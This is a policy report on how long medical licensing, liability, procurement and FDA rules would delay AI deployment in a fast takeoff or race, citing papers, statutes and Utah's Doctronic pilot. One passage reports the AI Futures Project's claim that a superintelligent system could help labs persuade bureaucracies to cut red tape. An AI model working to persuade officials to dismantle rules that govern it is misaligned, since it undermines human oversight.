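# How long legal barriers to AI deployment would last in a fast takeoff or race

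## Which legal barriers are meant, and how their duration is counted

A legal barrier to AI deployment is a rule that stops or delays the use of an AI system that can technically do the task. Such rules are common in medicine, law and finance, where the state reserves some work for licensed people, and in markets where a regulator must clear a product before anyone may sell it. Legislators wrote most of these rules before modern AI, for human professionals and ordinary machines, but the rules now apply to software that can do some of the same work. It is unclear how long they would last if AI improved very quickly or if governments came under strong pressure to use it.

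A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. In a gradual takeoff, AI systems improve over decades, as each small improvement automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the proceeds go toward the next improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary by a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario of superhuman AI, puts a fast takeoff at about a year. A race is competition between states or companies that each fear falling behind. The two are often discussed together, but countries can race over a technology that improves slowly, and a laboratory could go through a fast takeoff with no close rival.

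AI may be able to do a task long before it is widely used for it. The time between the two is the capability–impact gap. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that on a set of 220 professional tasks, expert judges preferred the work of GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026, to a human professional's, or called it a tie, 83 percent of the time. Yet the researchers whom Tawil calls "the patient" expect adoption to take decades, because firms must reorganize around AI, nobody has settled who pays for its mistakes, and licensing rules restrict which tasks it may legally perform. Law is only one of these causes, and nobody knows how much of the gap it accounts for. Lifting a rule shortens the gap only by the delay that rule was causing.

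### Four families of barrier

An AI system might diagnose as well as a doctor, and a public hospital in an American state might want to let it see patients on its own, from the first question to the prescription. Four kinds of rules would stand in the way, and different people are in charge of each.

Professional licensing keeps the system from prescribing. State legislatures reserve prescribing for licensed people, federal law adds its own limits, and state medical boards oversee the license holders. A legislature can amend its rules, and in a few states officials can waive them for a single company. Utah waived its rules for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions, through what ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes as a "regulatory sandbox". The state's medical licensing board, which normally applies the rules, did not grant the waiver.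 Its head learned of the program from news reports of the January launch, and in March eleven board members asked the state to halt it.

Attempts to go further have mostly stalled. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill that would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, would accept authorizing an AI system to perform a defined clinical function but insists that this is not a license to practice medicine.

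Liability works less directly. Judges decide who pays when a patient is harmed, legislatures can cap or shift the damages, and insurers decide whether to cover the risk. If no insurer will cover the diagnostic system, the hospital would have to pay every claim itself. Some insurers already refuse. Medical Protection, a British indemnity organization, states in *New position* (2025) that it helps member doctors with claims over AI where a human remains the decision maker, but excludes fully autonomous systems.

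The situation in the United States is less settled. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Its author, Gregory Allen, argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is "effectively prohibited". That may be too strong for now, since by Allen's own account most existing business policies still cover AI, and insurers may not use the exclusions they have won. Allen recommends independent verification bodies as a remedy, which the paper's funder, Fathom, also promotes. Legislators can also address the problem by limiting damages or having the government absorb the largest losses, as Congress did for nuclear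 operators in 1957.

Procurement rules govern what the hospital may buy with public money. US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration issue jointly under statutes from Congress. States and counties have their own purchasing codes, which typically require competitive bids and may add security reviews or proof of insurance. The body that wrote a code can change it, and many codes let officials skip the bidding when a need is urgent. A private clinic doesn't face this barrier, but it does face the other three.

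The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles product approval under powers from Congress. It can clear the diagnostic system for sale, exempt a whole class of low-risk software, or, in a declared emergency, allow an unapproved product on weaker evidence through an emergency use authorization. The agency is still working out the rules for this kind of AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked how to assess such products before and after sale. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments. In some of them, provider groups pressed the agency to make technology companies responsible for how the devices perform, as Vaidya (2026) describes in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

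The line between licensing and approval is disputed. States oversee medical professionals and the federal government oversees medical technology, and an AI that prescribes looks like both. Doctronic's executives consider their chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state law, and they would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* worry that the agency may lack authority over devices that do a doctor's job. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives that January, would settle the matter by letting an AI count as a prescriber only if the state authorized it and the FDA had cleared it.

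### Recognition, decision and use

The delay between a pressure and its effect on patients has three parts. The recognition lag runs from the start of the pressure until officials accept that the rules must change. The decision lag runs from that acceptance to the legal act that lifts or suspends the barrier. These two lags together make up the relaxation lag. The use lag then runs from the legal act to widespread use of what it permits.

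Economists have long counted government delay in much the same way. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the response to a downturn into the time from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effects. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* calls these the recognition, legislative and implementation lags. According to the chapter, it takes some months for the statistics to show a slowdown and a few more to confirm a recession, and then a bill must go through committees and votes and be signed. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* uses only two lags. The inside lag is the time before the government acts, and the outside lag is the time before the act takes effect. These match relaxation lag and use lag.

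Friedman argued for automatic responses, such as tax receipts that fall in a recession, because nobody has to notice a problem before they start. Legal barriers have few equivalents, but the Cicero Institute's bill contains one. A state would have 90 days to decide on a company's application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would get a provisional license based on its sworn statement. This would limit the decision lag for each applicant, but only after a legislature had passed the bill.

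The comparison with economic policy is inexact because a tax cut needs one act from one government, while the hospital needs permissions from several bodies that do not answer to each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis begins in January. The state waives its prescribing rule after four months, the county relaxes its purchasing code after six, the FDA clears the system after ten, and the legislature caps damages after eighteen. The hospital cannot let the system work alone until month eighteen. If R is the recognition lag and D the decision lag for each barrier, the relaxation lag for the whole task is the largest R + D among the four, provided the bodies work at the same time. If one waits for another, their delays add up instead. For example, a purchasing office may want to see FDA clearance before it asks for bids.

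It follows that the date on which a government lifted "the rule" can be a poor guide to when anything changed.

### Why repeal does not by itself produce use

If the legislature repealed the prescribing rule tomorrow, the hospital's insurance contract would not change with it. Allen quotes an exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley that bars coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the hospital could lose its coverage just because a patient's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. New kinds of policy will probably come, but the cyberattack insurance market took roughly twenty years to mature. Insurers therefore appear twice in the count. The law of damages is a legal barrier, and the time insurers take to rewrite their policies after a legislature changes that law is part of the use lag.

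The hospital's board has to agree as well. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner 2026, Newsweek) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that health systems are "deeply concerned about the use of agents in high-risk use cases". Professional custom can also be an obstacle. The AMA states its view in a headline on its site, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, and doctors who share that view can decline to refer patients to the system or to act on its findings.

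Utah has tested this on a small scale. Doctronic could start in January 2026. In July, human doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. In November, ten months after launch, Tanner found the pilot still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing each request, even though renewing prescriptions is about the simplest task in medicine. Some of this delay is a remaining legal barrier, since the review phase is one of the program's safeguards. In practice, it is hard to distinguish a conditional permission from a slow start. The state's next pilot is similar. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages.

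Utah is also drafting a permanent law for 2027, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that it would not protect against malpractice claims. If it passes in that form, the state will have relaxed licensing and left liability unchanged.

Use of a technology can lag for decades even without a legal barrier. Tawil recounts that factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity because owners had to redesign the factory floor. Forty years is probably a poor forecast for AI, since software needs less rebuilding than a factory does, but the example shows that the use lag can be much longer than any plausible time for changing a statute.

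### Deployment and development

All four families restrict deployment, meaning the use of AI on or for the public, but hardly affect development. The company that built the diagnostic system can have a thousand copies of it write code, run experiments and design a successor inside its own data center. This work needs no medical license because there are no patients, and no FDA clearance because the company is selling nothing. Procurement rules don't apply because no public body is buying. The company could still be liable if an experiment harmed outsiders, but it does not need a hospital's insurer to agree before it begins.

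The argument for a fast takeoff in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* depends on separating two limits that skeptics name, one on AI progress itself (mainly computing power) and one on automating the economy (factory building times, regulations). If AI can speed up AI research using the computers a company already has, the limits on the economy do not slow the research. The result is "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". The company might not even release its new models along the way, preferring to use its computing power to develop the next one. People disagree about how much research would speed up with fixed computing power, and the estimate of a year is based partly on researchers' guesses about how much AI helpers would speed up their own work. Whatever the answer, AI capability can rise while every legal barrier remains in place.

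A one-year takeoff would end before the hospital in the invented example got its last permission in month eighteen. In a gradual takeoff, those eighteen months would be a minor delay.

Some laws do apply to AI development. Illinois and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside audits, and research that needs patients, power plants or new factories also requires permits. Congress has a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would treat development and use differently. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states would keep their authority over how people use them. Allen notes that nobody has settled where the line between development and use would fall. Wherever it falls, Congress could pass a law to speed up AI without changing a state's prescribing rules.

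### Three pressures

Governments might lift barriers early for many reasons, but three pressures matter most here: economic shock, military urgency and rivalry with China.

An economic shock could come from AI itself. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It is unclear whether this would weaken or strengthen legal barriers to AI. A government with slow growth might want AI in every hospital, while one facing angry unemployed professionals might protect their jobs. Tawil lists "selectively slowing adoption" among the possible responses.

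Military urgency arises when war or the threat of war makes officials want a capability at once. Rivalry with China can create pressure even in peacetime. According to Tawil, some American policymakers already treat the spread of AI through the economy as a national security matter because China is spreading it through its own industry. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that if full automation meant growth of 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation meant 25 percent, a country with a rival close behind could not safely wait much more than a year. These growth rates are only illustrative, and the argument holds only if governments expect something like them.

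The response to some of these pressures is also easier to time than the response to others. A war usually has a first day, and a recession has a starting month, though economists agree on it only afterward. Rivalry with China has been building for years and has no obvious start, so its recognition lag depends heavily on which event one counts from.

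## Arguments from incentives: why barriers might fall, hold or multiply

Even in a recession, a war or a race with a rival, a rule changes only if someone wants to change it and has the power to do so, and someone else usually wants to keep it. Predictions about how long legal barriers to AI would last therefore depend mostly on incentives, and these predictions conflict. Some writers expect barriers to fall because AI is too valuable to restrict. Others expect them to hold because the people who lose from AI are better organized than those who gain. Still others expect new barriers because harm and fear lead people to demand rules.

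### Too valuable to restrict

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that legal barriers would fall. Both worked at the time for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They asked whether AI that can replace human workers across the economy would bring "explosive growth", defined as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year, and they treated regulation as one of nine objections.

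Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that regulation might delay AI's economic impact but was "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They argue that AI that could do most human work would be worth far more than any other recent invention and might give a country an overwhelming military advantage. Governments would therefore have strong reasons to allow it, and companies would have strong reasons to get around any rule against it. To block explosive growth, restrictions would have to hold for decades over a large part of the world, perhaps all of it. Enforcement would also get harder with time. Inspectors can find a giant data center, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Their paper cites one estimate that efficiency in computer vision doubles every nine months and another that it doubles every sixteen.

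In their view, the incentives to adopt AI resemble the incentives to acquire nuclear weapons more than those to build nuclear power. Strict regulation has held back nuclear power, while arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They also cited Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its lead in the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints and workers left illegally, and Britain repealed the bans once they looked futile.

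The British case is weak evidence that legal barriers are short-lived, because the bans stayed in law for about sixty years even though they didn't work. It shows that people can evade barriers, but some rules are easier to evade than others. A mechanic could leave Britain with drawings in a trunk, but a hospital cannot evade a ban on AI prescribing in the same way, because a pharmacist has to accept the prescription.

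Erdil and Besiroglu were asking whether regulation could hold growth at historical rates for several decades. A two-year delay would hardly affect the answer, but it would outlast a one-year takeoff. Erdil also does not expect a fast takeoff. His median date for US growth above 5 percent a year is between 2055 and 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

Neither author seems to have softened this view since. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) restated it more strongly, writing that barriers "only delay the inevitable". They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate all jobs, and ended it by inviting software engineers to apply. Erdil makes a similar argument about institutions in general. In an April 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that British abolitionists had changed history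 by persuading people that slavery was wrong. Erdil answered that slavery ended mainly because it had become inefficient, and that the legal ties binding European peasants to the land had also become inefficient. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

Even Barnett and colleagues concede in their 2025 essay that governments may be able to delay or regulate the use of a technology. They argue that this is easier when the technology has a close substitute. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job at nearly the same price, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute. The substitute for an AI that diagnoses patients is a doctor. While the AI is only about as good as a doctor, a licensing rule that blocks it does society fairly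 little harm and could survive for a long time. The rule does more harm where no doctor is available, or once the AI can do things that no doctor can. If Barnett and colleagues are right, barriers should fall unevenly, and some might outlast the takeoff.

### Whether rules cost a country the race

The argument from rivalry also depends on the premise that rules slow a country down enough to matter. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, attacks this premise in the law review article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, oversight causes serious delay, and being first makes a country safer.

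Abiri presents evidence that leads in AI have not lasted. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. Abiri also argues that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox, a supervised trial for new products, which cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, starting with a 1992 law on user fees. China also regulates AI, and its regulators held back a chatbot from the technology company Baidu for roughly six months while they assessed its security. Abiri contends that deregulation spreads dangerous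 capabilities to rivals and criminals, which leaves the country that rushes more exposed.

Several of these examples are also evidence that regulation causes delay. If a sandbox saves 40 percent of the time, the ordinary procedure is slow. The FDA's reforms removed more than sixteen months from a typical review, so the old process had been adding at least that much delay. Baidu lost half a year. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules slow firms down, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The distinction between good and bad design is fair, but most barriers to AI deployment are old rules that weren't designed for AI.

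The FDA has made a similar complaint about one of its own procedures. According to *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion article, the agency said in its 2027 budget request that a slow and duplicative process was helping to push early-stage drug research to China and Australia, and it proposed a faster route for some trials. The article argues that the same reasoning should apply to medical AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, doubts that legislators can write good technology rules early, because forecasts are unreliable and industries capture their regulators. It favors letting judges adapt existing law case by case.

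Abiri's point about short leads is also weaker in a fast takeoff, because the figures behind it come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI made research many times faster, a three-month lead could mean a very large gap in capability. Abiri accepts that a temporary lead might be worth the sacrifices if it brought decisive benefits, but doubts that it would.

How long barriers last may depend less on whether loosening regulation helps a country win the AI race than on whether officials believe it does. Many officials do believe it. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it without "European-style regulations", and OpenAI and Google asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state rules on similar grounds. China's government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, though it kept security assessments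 and censorship. However, this belief doesn't always remove barriers. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which its supporters called necessary to beat China, but it never became law.

### Professions with something to lose

*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a LessWrong forum essay written in response to ChatGPT, predicts that language models will threaten lawyers, doctors, journalists and managers. These people are unusually close to power, since civil servants, members of Congress and political donors mostly come from the same class. ChatGPT also let them try, at home, the technology that might replace them. The essay therefore predicts bans on AI in certain professions, wider occupational licensing, liability for developers, and permits that favor large companies willing to stay out of some markets.

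Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organize more easily than a large group whose members each gain a little. Doctors, for example, have the AMA, while patients who would save a few dollars on each prescription have no equivalent organization.

A commenter on the essay questioned whether the gains are so diffuse, arguing that if AI makes nearly everyone much better off, including the professionals it threatens, the coalition against it may never form. Fear of China would weaken that coalition further, and so would technology companies, which could block a new federal law by winning over any one of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. The essay's author replied that agencies can act without Congress by stretching their existing powers, as a federal health agency did when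 it halted evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the Supreme Court ended that moratorium in August 2021, which suggests that courts can limit this kind of action.

The commenter's point about vetoes is a reason to expect existing rules to last, because if a new restriction can be blocked at five points, so can a repeal. The protectionist argument is therefore more convincing about existing barriers than about new ones.

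Professional opposition to AI has a mixed record so far. Bills to license AI for medical practice failed in Idaho and Iowa, though it is not clear that doctors' opposition was the reason. In Utah, eleven members of the medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, but the pilot was still running eight months later. A profession may find it easier to block a statute than a waiver that an official can grant alone.

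Not all workers and companies have the incentives the argument assumes. City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* describes a proposal by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson to loosen licensing laws so that more workers can benefit from AI. A nurse who could do more of a doctor's work with AI would have reason to support that. Some AI companies, meanwhile, may come to favor the barriers. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that rules for medical AI are keeping new firms out and concentrating the market. A company that has already paid for FDA clearance might not want later competitors to get it cheaply.

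Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for barriers to hold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, in large part because of caution about safety. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Regulators such as the FDA limit how fast such products can be adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep doing so. They reject fast-takeoff scenarios, but add that their argument would apply however fast AI methods improved, because companies would still have to build products, try them on real people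 and learn from the failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use the nuclear comparison, but they think the right precedent is nuclear power. An accident with a medical AI mostly harms the country that allowed it, so a government gains little by copying a careless rival. Countries never raced to build power stations the way they raced to build bombs, and public backlash held the industry back in many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of this argument. They also admit that leaders in a great-power conflict could choose to accept more accidents at home, though in 2025 they saw no sign of a rush to adopt AI haphazardly. Their disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu is partly about which uses of AI are in question, because the comparison with nuclear power fits a hospital's diagnostic system better than an AI that plans military operations, which is more like a weapon.

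In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published a direct reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals are among the most timid. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this use happened without any institution deciding on it. The reply adds that a superintelligent system could help AI laboratories persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

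This is good evidence against slow adoption, but it does not show that the legal barriers are weak. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still signs the prescription, so the licensing rule is intact. Informal use may even help the rule last, because it gives patients some of the benefit of AI and so reduces pressure for repeal. It remains illegal for the AI to work alone, which is how most of the labor savings would come about.

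An AI doctor needs permission from several separate bodies, and a refusal by any one of them is enough to cause delay. Anyone who expects AI doctors to arrive quickly therefore has to explain why every one of those bodies would give way.

### New rules from harm and fear

Pressure can also produce more rules. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, while politicians in Washington were talking about an arms race with China. Accidents have had the same effect in other fields. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a plunge in US share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading.

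Harm usually leads to rules only when people know what caused it. When a self-driving car hits someone, the cause is fairly obvious. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its license, which was a major reason it fell behind its competitor Waymo. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and regulators have been slow to act on them.

Job losses are somewhere in between, because a laid-off accountant can rarely prove that AI was responsible, but politicians do not have to wait for proof. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a video titled "AI could wipe out the working class" that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. A review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their case against drastic intervention does not cover laws on present harms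 such as job displacement. A legislature could therefore accept their argument and still pass laws to protect jobs.

Fear of misuse could lead the executive branch to add new barriers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how restrictions could escalate. If a government stops a company from releasing a model that could help hackers, the restriction soon fails unless it also covers models that anyone can download, which are only months behind. Covering those requires a licensing system for new models, and perhaps controls on what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer to strengthen likely targets, such as hospitals and power grids, but that takes money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few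 AI companies. The gridlock that protects old rules from repeal therefore also makes new executive restrictions more tempting. The essay mentions the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an early example.

Rules that come from fear do not always last. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back, and Barnett and colleagues say the effort collapsed within five years. But the surveillance powers the government built up after a wave of dynamite bombings lasted longer. One plausible reason is that online shops and banks needed encryption, while no industry had a comparable stake in ending surveillance.

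### What economic crises have done to regulation

An economic shock could strengthen any of these forces, and economists have studied which ones crises usually strengthen. Most of their work concerns inflation, budgets and banking, so it applies to medical licensing only by analogy.

Drazen and Grilli (1993), in *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms*, gave a theoretical reason to expect barriers to loosen in a crisis. In their model, interest groups all suffer from a bad policy, but each holds out in the hope that another will bear the cost of fixing it. Very high inflation makes waiting more painful, so the groups settle sooner, and a crisis can leave everyone better off. In the case of AI, doctors and insurers might hold out over who pays for an AI's mistakes until a shortage of care pushed them to settle.

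Drazen and Easterly (2001) tested whether crises lead to reform by comparing how countries in extreme and moderate trouble did afterward. The extreme cases later improved more on inflation and on the gap between official and black-market exchange rates. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* found no such pattern for budget deficits, trade-related deficits or shrinking economies. A wave of AI layoffs would look more like a slump than like hyperinflation, so the result gives little support to the idea that it would lead governments to drop old rules. The study also measured economic outcomes, which are an indirect sign of whether any law changed.

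Financial crises seem to make agreement harder. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2014) combined evidence from the US recession of 2008–09 with data from a large panel of countries. It found that politics became more polarized and fragmented after financial crises, and that the resulting stalemate made major reform less likely. In the US, creditors used the political system more effectively than debtors did. That fits the protectionist argument that in a crisis the organized side keeps its advantages and the barriers it favors.

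In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government from the late nineteenth century onward, the economist Robert Higgs argued that wars and depressions expand government power, which afterward shrinks only partway back. This "ratchet" would make rules adopted in a crisis long-lived. His evidence is a reading of a few large episodes in one country, so it doesn't show how often crises reduce government power instead.

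One of those episodes produced something close to a legal barrier against capable machines. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, about three and a half months after taking office and more than three and a half years after the stock market crash. Many people then blamed the Depression on too much production and too few jobs. The act let each industry write a code of "fair competition" and, to make this possible, exempted the codes from antitrust law. The codes set minimum wages and maximum hours, and some limited output. Under the cotton code, a mill could run its machines for no more than two forty-hour shifts a week, however much cloth they could make. The Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935, when unemployment was still very high.

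## What existing statutes let officials suspend, and what needs a legislature

Incentives affect whether officials want to lift a rule, but the law determines how quickly they can. Some statutes contain a standing emergency power, which lets an official suspend or shorten a rule without new legislation. The decision lag can then be as short as the time it takes to draft and sign an order. Without such a power, officials have to go through ordinary rulemaking or ask a legislature, which usually takes months or years. Statutes therefore set a lower limit on the decision lag, but the recognition lag can't be predicted from them, because officials can hold a power for months before agreeing that they need it.

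### Licensing

Most state legislatures have given their governor the power to suspend some laws in an emergency. In Texas, for example, the governor may suspend agency rules and statutes on state procedures if strict compliance would hinder the response to a disaster, which means widespread loss of life or property, or the imminent threat of it. A suspension order can take effect the day the governor signs it. The disaster declaration lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it.

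Governors have mostly used these powers to let more people practice, such as doctors from other states. Letting software prescribe would be a larger step, because the governor would have to suspend the rule that a prescriber must be a licensed human and explain how this helps with the disaster. That explanation might be plausible after a hurricane closed half of a state's clinics, but it would be hard to defend in a recession, when the clinics are open and patients have less money. Utah could grant its Doctronic waiver without an emergency because its legislature had already created a standing power to relax rules for AI companies. Officials could use a power like that in a recession or a race, but few states have one.

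A president cannot suspend state licensing nationwide by order alone. States license doctors under their general power to protect health and safety, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1889. Federal law overrides state law, but a president's order does so only if it rests on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers. The Court required such a basis in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Declaring a national emergency only activates powers that Congress has already put in other statutes, and none of them is a general power to suspend state licensing laws. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides a state rule, but it cannot order a state legislature to repeal one.

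A federal waiver may do little. For example, under Section 1135 of the Social Security Act, the federal health secretary can let Medicare pay a doctor licensed in another state during a declared emergency. But the doctor still needs permission from the state where the patient is.

Congress has gone further for epidemics. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 (42 U.S.C. § 247d-6d), the health secretary can issue a declaration that covers particular drugs, vaccines or devices. The secretary must first determine that there is a public health emergency or a "credible risk" of a future one. While the declaration is in force, no state may apply a conflicting law on who can prescribe or administer those products. The secretary chooses the end date, and no court may review the declaration.

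The override protects "qualified persons", who are either people authorized under state law or members of a category that the secretary names. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the secretary named pharmacists who vaccinated children, so they were covered regardless of state law (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A later amendment covered health workers who treated patients in other states by video or phone, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

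It is unclear whether the secretary could name an AI, because the act defines a person to include corporations and other entities, and software is neither. But on a literal reading, the secretary could name the companies that operate a medical AI, and doing so would override state prescribing rules. This would be a very aggressive use of the act, and a company that relied on it could expect a court challenge.

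The product must also generally be a drug, biological product or device for use against an epidemic or its effects, and the FDA must have cleared it, authorized it for emergency use or exempted it for research. An AI that prescribes antivirals in a flu pandemic might qualify. Doctronic's routine renewals probably would not, although officials have interpreted the required link to an epidemic broadly. They covered ordinary childhood vaccines because the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced vaccination rates, and the Congressional Research Service notes that lower rates would lead to more infectious disease.

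### Liability

A PREP Act declaration also removes most liability for the products it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1*, the immunity extends to manufacturers and distributors, to the people who administer the product, and to state and local governments that run programs. The statute's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who supplies or licenses intellectual property, a service or a component. The developer of an AI model used in a covered device would therefore probably share the immunity of the company that sold the device.

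Patients could sue only over death or serious physical injury from willful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than negligence. They would have to sue in one federal court in Washington and prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. A federal fund can compensate people for some injuries instead.

Immunity under the PREP Act can start before the declaration that grants it. The Covid-19 declaration was issued on March 17, 2020, but applied from February 4, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Immunity Protections for Product Manufacturers and Distributors Under the PREP Act*. On paper this makes the decision lag negative by six weeks, but a cautious hospital would not start using a product in the hope that immunity would arrive later.

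Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows the president to authorize agencies with national defense functions to make contracts without following the usual contract laws. An agency head can use it to promise that the government will cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks. The power exists only during a declared national emergency and for six months afterward, but the United States has had at least one such emergency in force since 1979. The protection requires a federal contract, so an AI company that ran systems for the Defense Department might get it, but a private hospital with no such contract could not.

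The SAFETY Act of 2002 is narrower because it limits liability only for claims that arise from an act of terrorism. Congress wanted companies to sell security technology without fear of ruinous lawsuits after an attack. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which aims to decide about 120 days after receiving a complete application. Approval lasts five to eight years and caps the company's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The technology can be software, so an AI that screens airport baggage could qualify.

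Courts, not executive officials, decide whether the government contractor defense applies. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of dangers it knew about. An AI company might struggle to show that the government had approved the feature that did the harm, because a model's behavior comes largely from training and its developer often can't specify that behavior in advance. The company would learn whether the defense worked only when a court ruled.

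None of these protections would shield a private hospital from liability for a misdiagnosis in an ordinary year. State law would determine who pays, and only the state legislature or Congress could change it quickly.

### Procurement

The triggers in procurement law are much looser. Federal agencies must normally let companies compete for contracts, but they may limit competition when a need is so urgent and compelling that delay would seriously injure the government, financially or otherwise. Officials can write the justification after they award the contract, so the law need not delay the purchase. Poor planning doesn't justify using the exception, and the contract normally can't run for more than a year without the agency head's approval. The exception doesn't require a war or a disaster, so a federal hospital system could in principle use it to buy a diagnostic AI during a recession,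 if it showed why waiting for bids would cause serious harm.

Most procurement law doesn't apply to other transaction agreements. The Defense Department can use one to buy a prototype that would help the military. If it chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeded, it can move to production without a second competition. Neither step requires an emergency. The department has already used this type of agreement for advanced AI, in its 2025 deal with OpenAI.

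According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can also use Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) to make businesses accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Neither title generally requires a declared emergency, although some uses need specific findings, such as that a material is scarce and essential to national defense.

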